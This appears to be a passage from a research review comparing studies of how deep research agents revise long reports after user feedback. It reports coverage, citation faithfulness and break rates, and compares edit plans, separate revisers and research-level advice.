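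| Agent | Coverage: content | Coverage: format | Coverage: reflection | Faithfulness: content | Faithfulness: format | Faithfulness: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −5.9 | −3.2 | −2.1 | −14.5 | −14.4 | −6.6 |
| Sonar | −10.1 | −14.5 | −5.9 | −19.5 | −33.8 | −61.3 |
| LangChain | −8.5 | −6.4 | +3.6 | −6.9 | −3.6 | −5.5 |
| Tongyi | −5.0 | −7.4 | −0.3 | | | |
| DR Tulu | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.5 | −4.8 | −2.3 | −4.1 |

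Coverage fell even though revisions mostly added the missing content users asked for, because they also damaged content that was already there. For example, if a checklist has 20 equal requirements and a report fully covers 12 of them, its coverage is 60%. Meeting one more requirement adds 5 points. If the revision also damages 30% of the original 12, as was typical for content requests, that is 3.6 requirements. Losing half the credit for each lowers coverage by 9 points, for a net loss of 4.

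Reflection did less damage, with break rates of 9% to 21%, but it also helped little. Only LangChain's agent gained coverage. Sonar's faithfulness fell sharply because 68% of its reports had no citations after it reflected. OpenAI's agent lost citations less abruptly. Its reports averaged 20.6 supported claims at first and 11.4 after a content request.

Before the system checked a claim, a small model shortened each cited page to about a fifth of its length, which could remove the passage supporting the claim. This should affect first and revised reports alike, so it matters less for the changes in score than for the absolute scores. Two of the researchers reviewed 60 of the judge's coverage decisions, which determine the break rate, and agreed with 96% of them.

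Further rounds did not solve the problem. On 75 of the questions, Chen and colleagues ran three successive revisions, each with a new content request. By the end, every agent's coverage was 9 to 26 points below what it would have been if the agent had met every request and broken nothing. Agents also undid their own earlier fixes. Sonar's last version met only 66% of all the requests made to it, compared with 90% straight after the first request. Putting several requests in a single message gave higher coverage and lower break rates, so collecting comments probably works better than sending them one at a time.

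### Two remedies: an edit plan and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to limit the damage. The first is close to a direct test of planned editing. GPT-4.1 read the question, the report and the feedback, then wrote an edit plan made only of deletions, insertions and modifications. Each entry named a section, quoted a short phrase to mark the place, and described the change without drafting its wording. For the library report, an entry might say to insert the name of the branch that lends books after the sentence on the ten-week closure. The agent received this plan with instructions to make no other changes.

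In the other remedy, a general model, Qwen3-30B, did the revision in place of the agent. It received the report and the feedback and could run up to ten web searches. The table shows the results for content requests on the 75 questions, with coverage and faithfulness given as changes from the first report.

| Agent | Method | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Feedback only | −3.7 | −22.2 | 29.6% |
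| OpenAI | Edit plan | +2.2 | −26.3 | 16.1% |
| OpenAI | Separate reviser | +5.1 | −30.4 | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu | Feedback only | +0.6 | −4.1 | 25.6% |
| DR Tulu | Edit plan | +3.4 | +1.3 | 14.1% |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | +5.8 | −8.4 | 9.5% |

The edit plan cut the break rate by almost half for both agents and turned OpenAI's loss of coverage into a gain. This is good evidence that planned edits help preserve a long report, but the experiment combined the plan with an instruction to leave everything else unchanged, which might have achieved much of the effect on its own. The plan helped much less with format requests, where break rates fell from 19.1% to 14.5% for OpenAI and from 13.1% to 12.1% for DR Tulu, and coverage still dropped slightly.

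The plan did not protect OpenAI's citations. After content requests, faithfulness fell by 26 points with the plan and by 22 without it. For both agents, the separate reviser preserved content best but did worst on citations. A plausible reason for the poor citations, which the study did not test, is that the reviser received only the finished report, so it could keep or drop citations but had little information about what the cited pages said. Chen and colleagues also did not try adding the missing requirement to the original question and having the agent write a new report, so the results do not show whether revising works better than starting again.

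### Feedback on the research instead of the text

Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested broader advice in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*. They ran LangChain's framework with three models on 50 research tasks. After each report, GPT-4.1 looked at which checklist items the report had met and missed, and inferred what had gone wrong in the research, such as relying on secondary sources. It then advised the agent on two or three themes, without repeating the checklist. The agent received its old report and the advice, did new research and rewrote the report.

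The table gives scores out of 100. The reflection column shows a separate test in which the agent revised its first report without advice. The last column gives the share of previously met requirements that the reports no longer met after the second round of advice.

| Model | First report | After reflection | One round of advice | Two rounds | Lost in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 18.6% |
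| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 9.0% |

All three models did more research when they reflected, yet their scores barely changed. DeepSeek, for example, gained 199 checklist items and lost 198. The agent therefore needs guidance on what to look for as well as new evidence. The advice provided this guidance, but it came from the same checklist used for scoring. The advice resembles the guided feedback in RefineBench and is probably better informed than most users' feedback would be.

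Advice could not help when the agent failed to find the evidence. On a task about a company's cash flow, the advice correctly told the agent to use quarterly filings, but the agent could not find one of the key figures. The rewrite also introduced an error into a previously correct figure, and the score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

The second round worked best for the model that kept more of its old report. DeepSeek reused 54% of its citations and 27% of its five-word sequences. GPT-4.1 reused 27% of its citations and 2% of its sequences, so it in effect wrote a new report and had to meet every old requirement again. Three models are too few to establish the cause, and DeepSeek's approach used far more computation. For both GPT models, the second round mostly helped reports that still had low scores. This is probably due in part to chance, as with the weak summaries in LLM-ReSum.

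### Why the findings conflict

The table sets the main findings next to the conditions that produced them.

| Test | Who revises | New evidence | What the scores reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM's outline | The writing model, before any prose | Yes | Coverage and organisation | Better, but no more verifiable |
| Test-Time Diffusion | The agent, after each search | Yes | Helpfulness and completeness | Better |
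| LongCat's editors | Editors limited to one section each | No | Checklists and readability | Little change in content, slightly more readable |
| Advice on the research | The agent, which rewrites the report | Yes, with guidance | Checklists | Much better once, mixed the second time |
| Mr Dre, content requests | The agent, usually with one request | Possible | Checklists and citation support | Request met, other content and citations damaged |
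| Mr Dre, edit plan | The agent, limited to listed changes | Possible | Checklists and citation support | Less damage, mixed effect on citations |

Results for agents in the LangChain framework varied greatly with the size of the request. With GPT-4.1-mini, a single content request lowered coverage by 8.5 points in Chen and colleagues' test, while advice on several themes raised the score by 15 points in Sabharwal and colleagues' test. In both cases the agent rewrote the report and lost some of its content, but only the broad advice added enough new content to outweigh the losses. Unlike Sabharwal and colleagues' yes-or-no scoring, the break rate also counts partial losses.

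Limiting how much the model rewrites should reduce the losses, as the edit plan did, though the gain may be small for shorter texts. *MemMend* (2026) compared local patches with full rewriting on 886 short answers. Patches gave 0.8 points more word overlap with the correct answers, but there was no clear difference according to an LLM judge.

The largest gap in the positive evidence is faithfulness, since the studies that found better reports mostly scored content and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues found that citation support usually fell after revision. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* gives some contrary evidence, crediting rounds of self-criticism with filling gaps in evidence and removing unsupported material, but only on its five topics.

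The agents in Mr Dre are also well behind the best of late 2026. Chen and colleagues tried the stronger o3 version of OpenAI's agent on ten questions, and it still broke 19.1% of covered requirements after a content request. In September 2026, the LongCat team scored newer commercial agents on DeepResearchBench II, including ChatGPT's with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude's with Opus 5. Their reports met 47% to 48% of the requirements that the benchmark draws from expert articles, so a revision could still add a lot. The team scored only first reports, and nobody appears to have published break rates for these agents. DeepSeek's lower losses suggest that some newer models preserve more of a report when they revise it.
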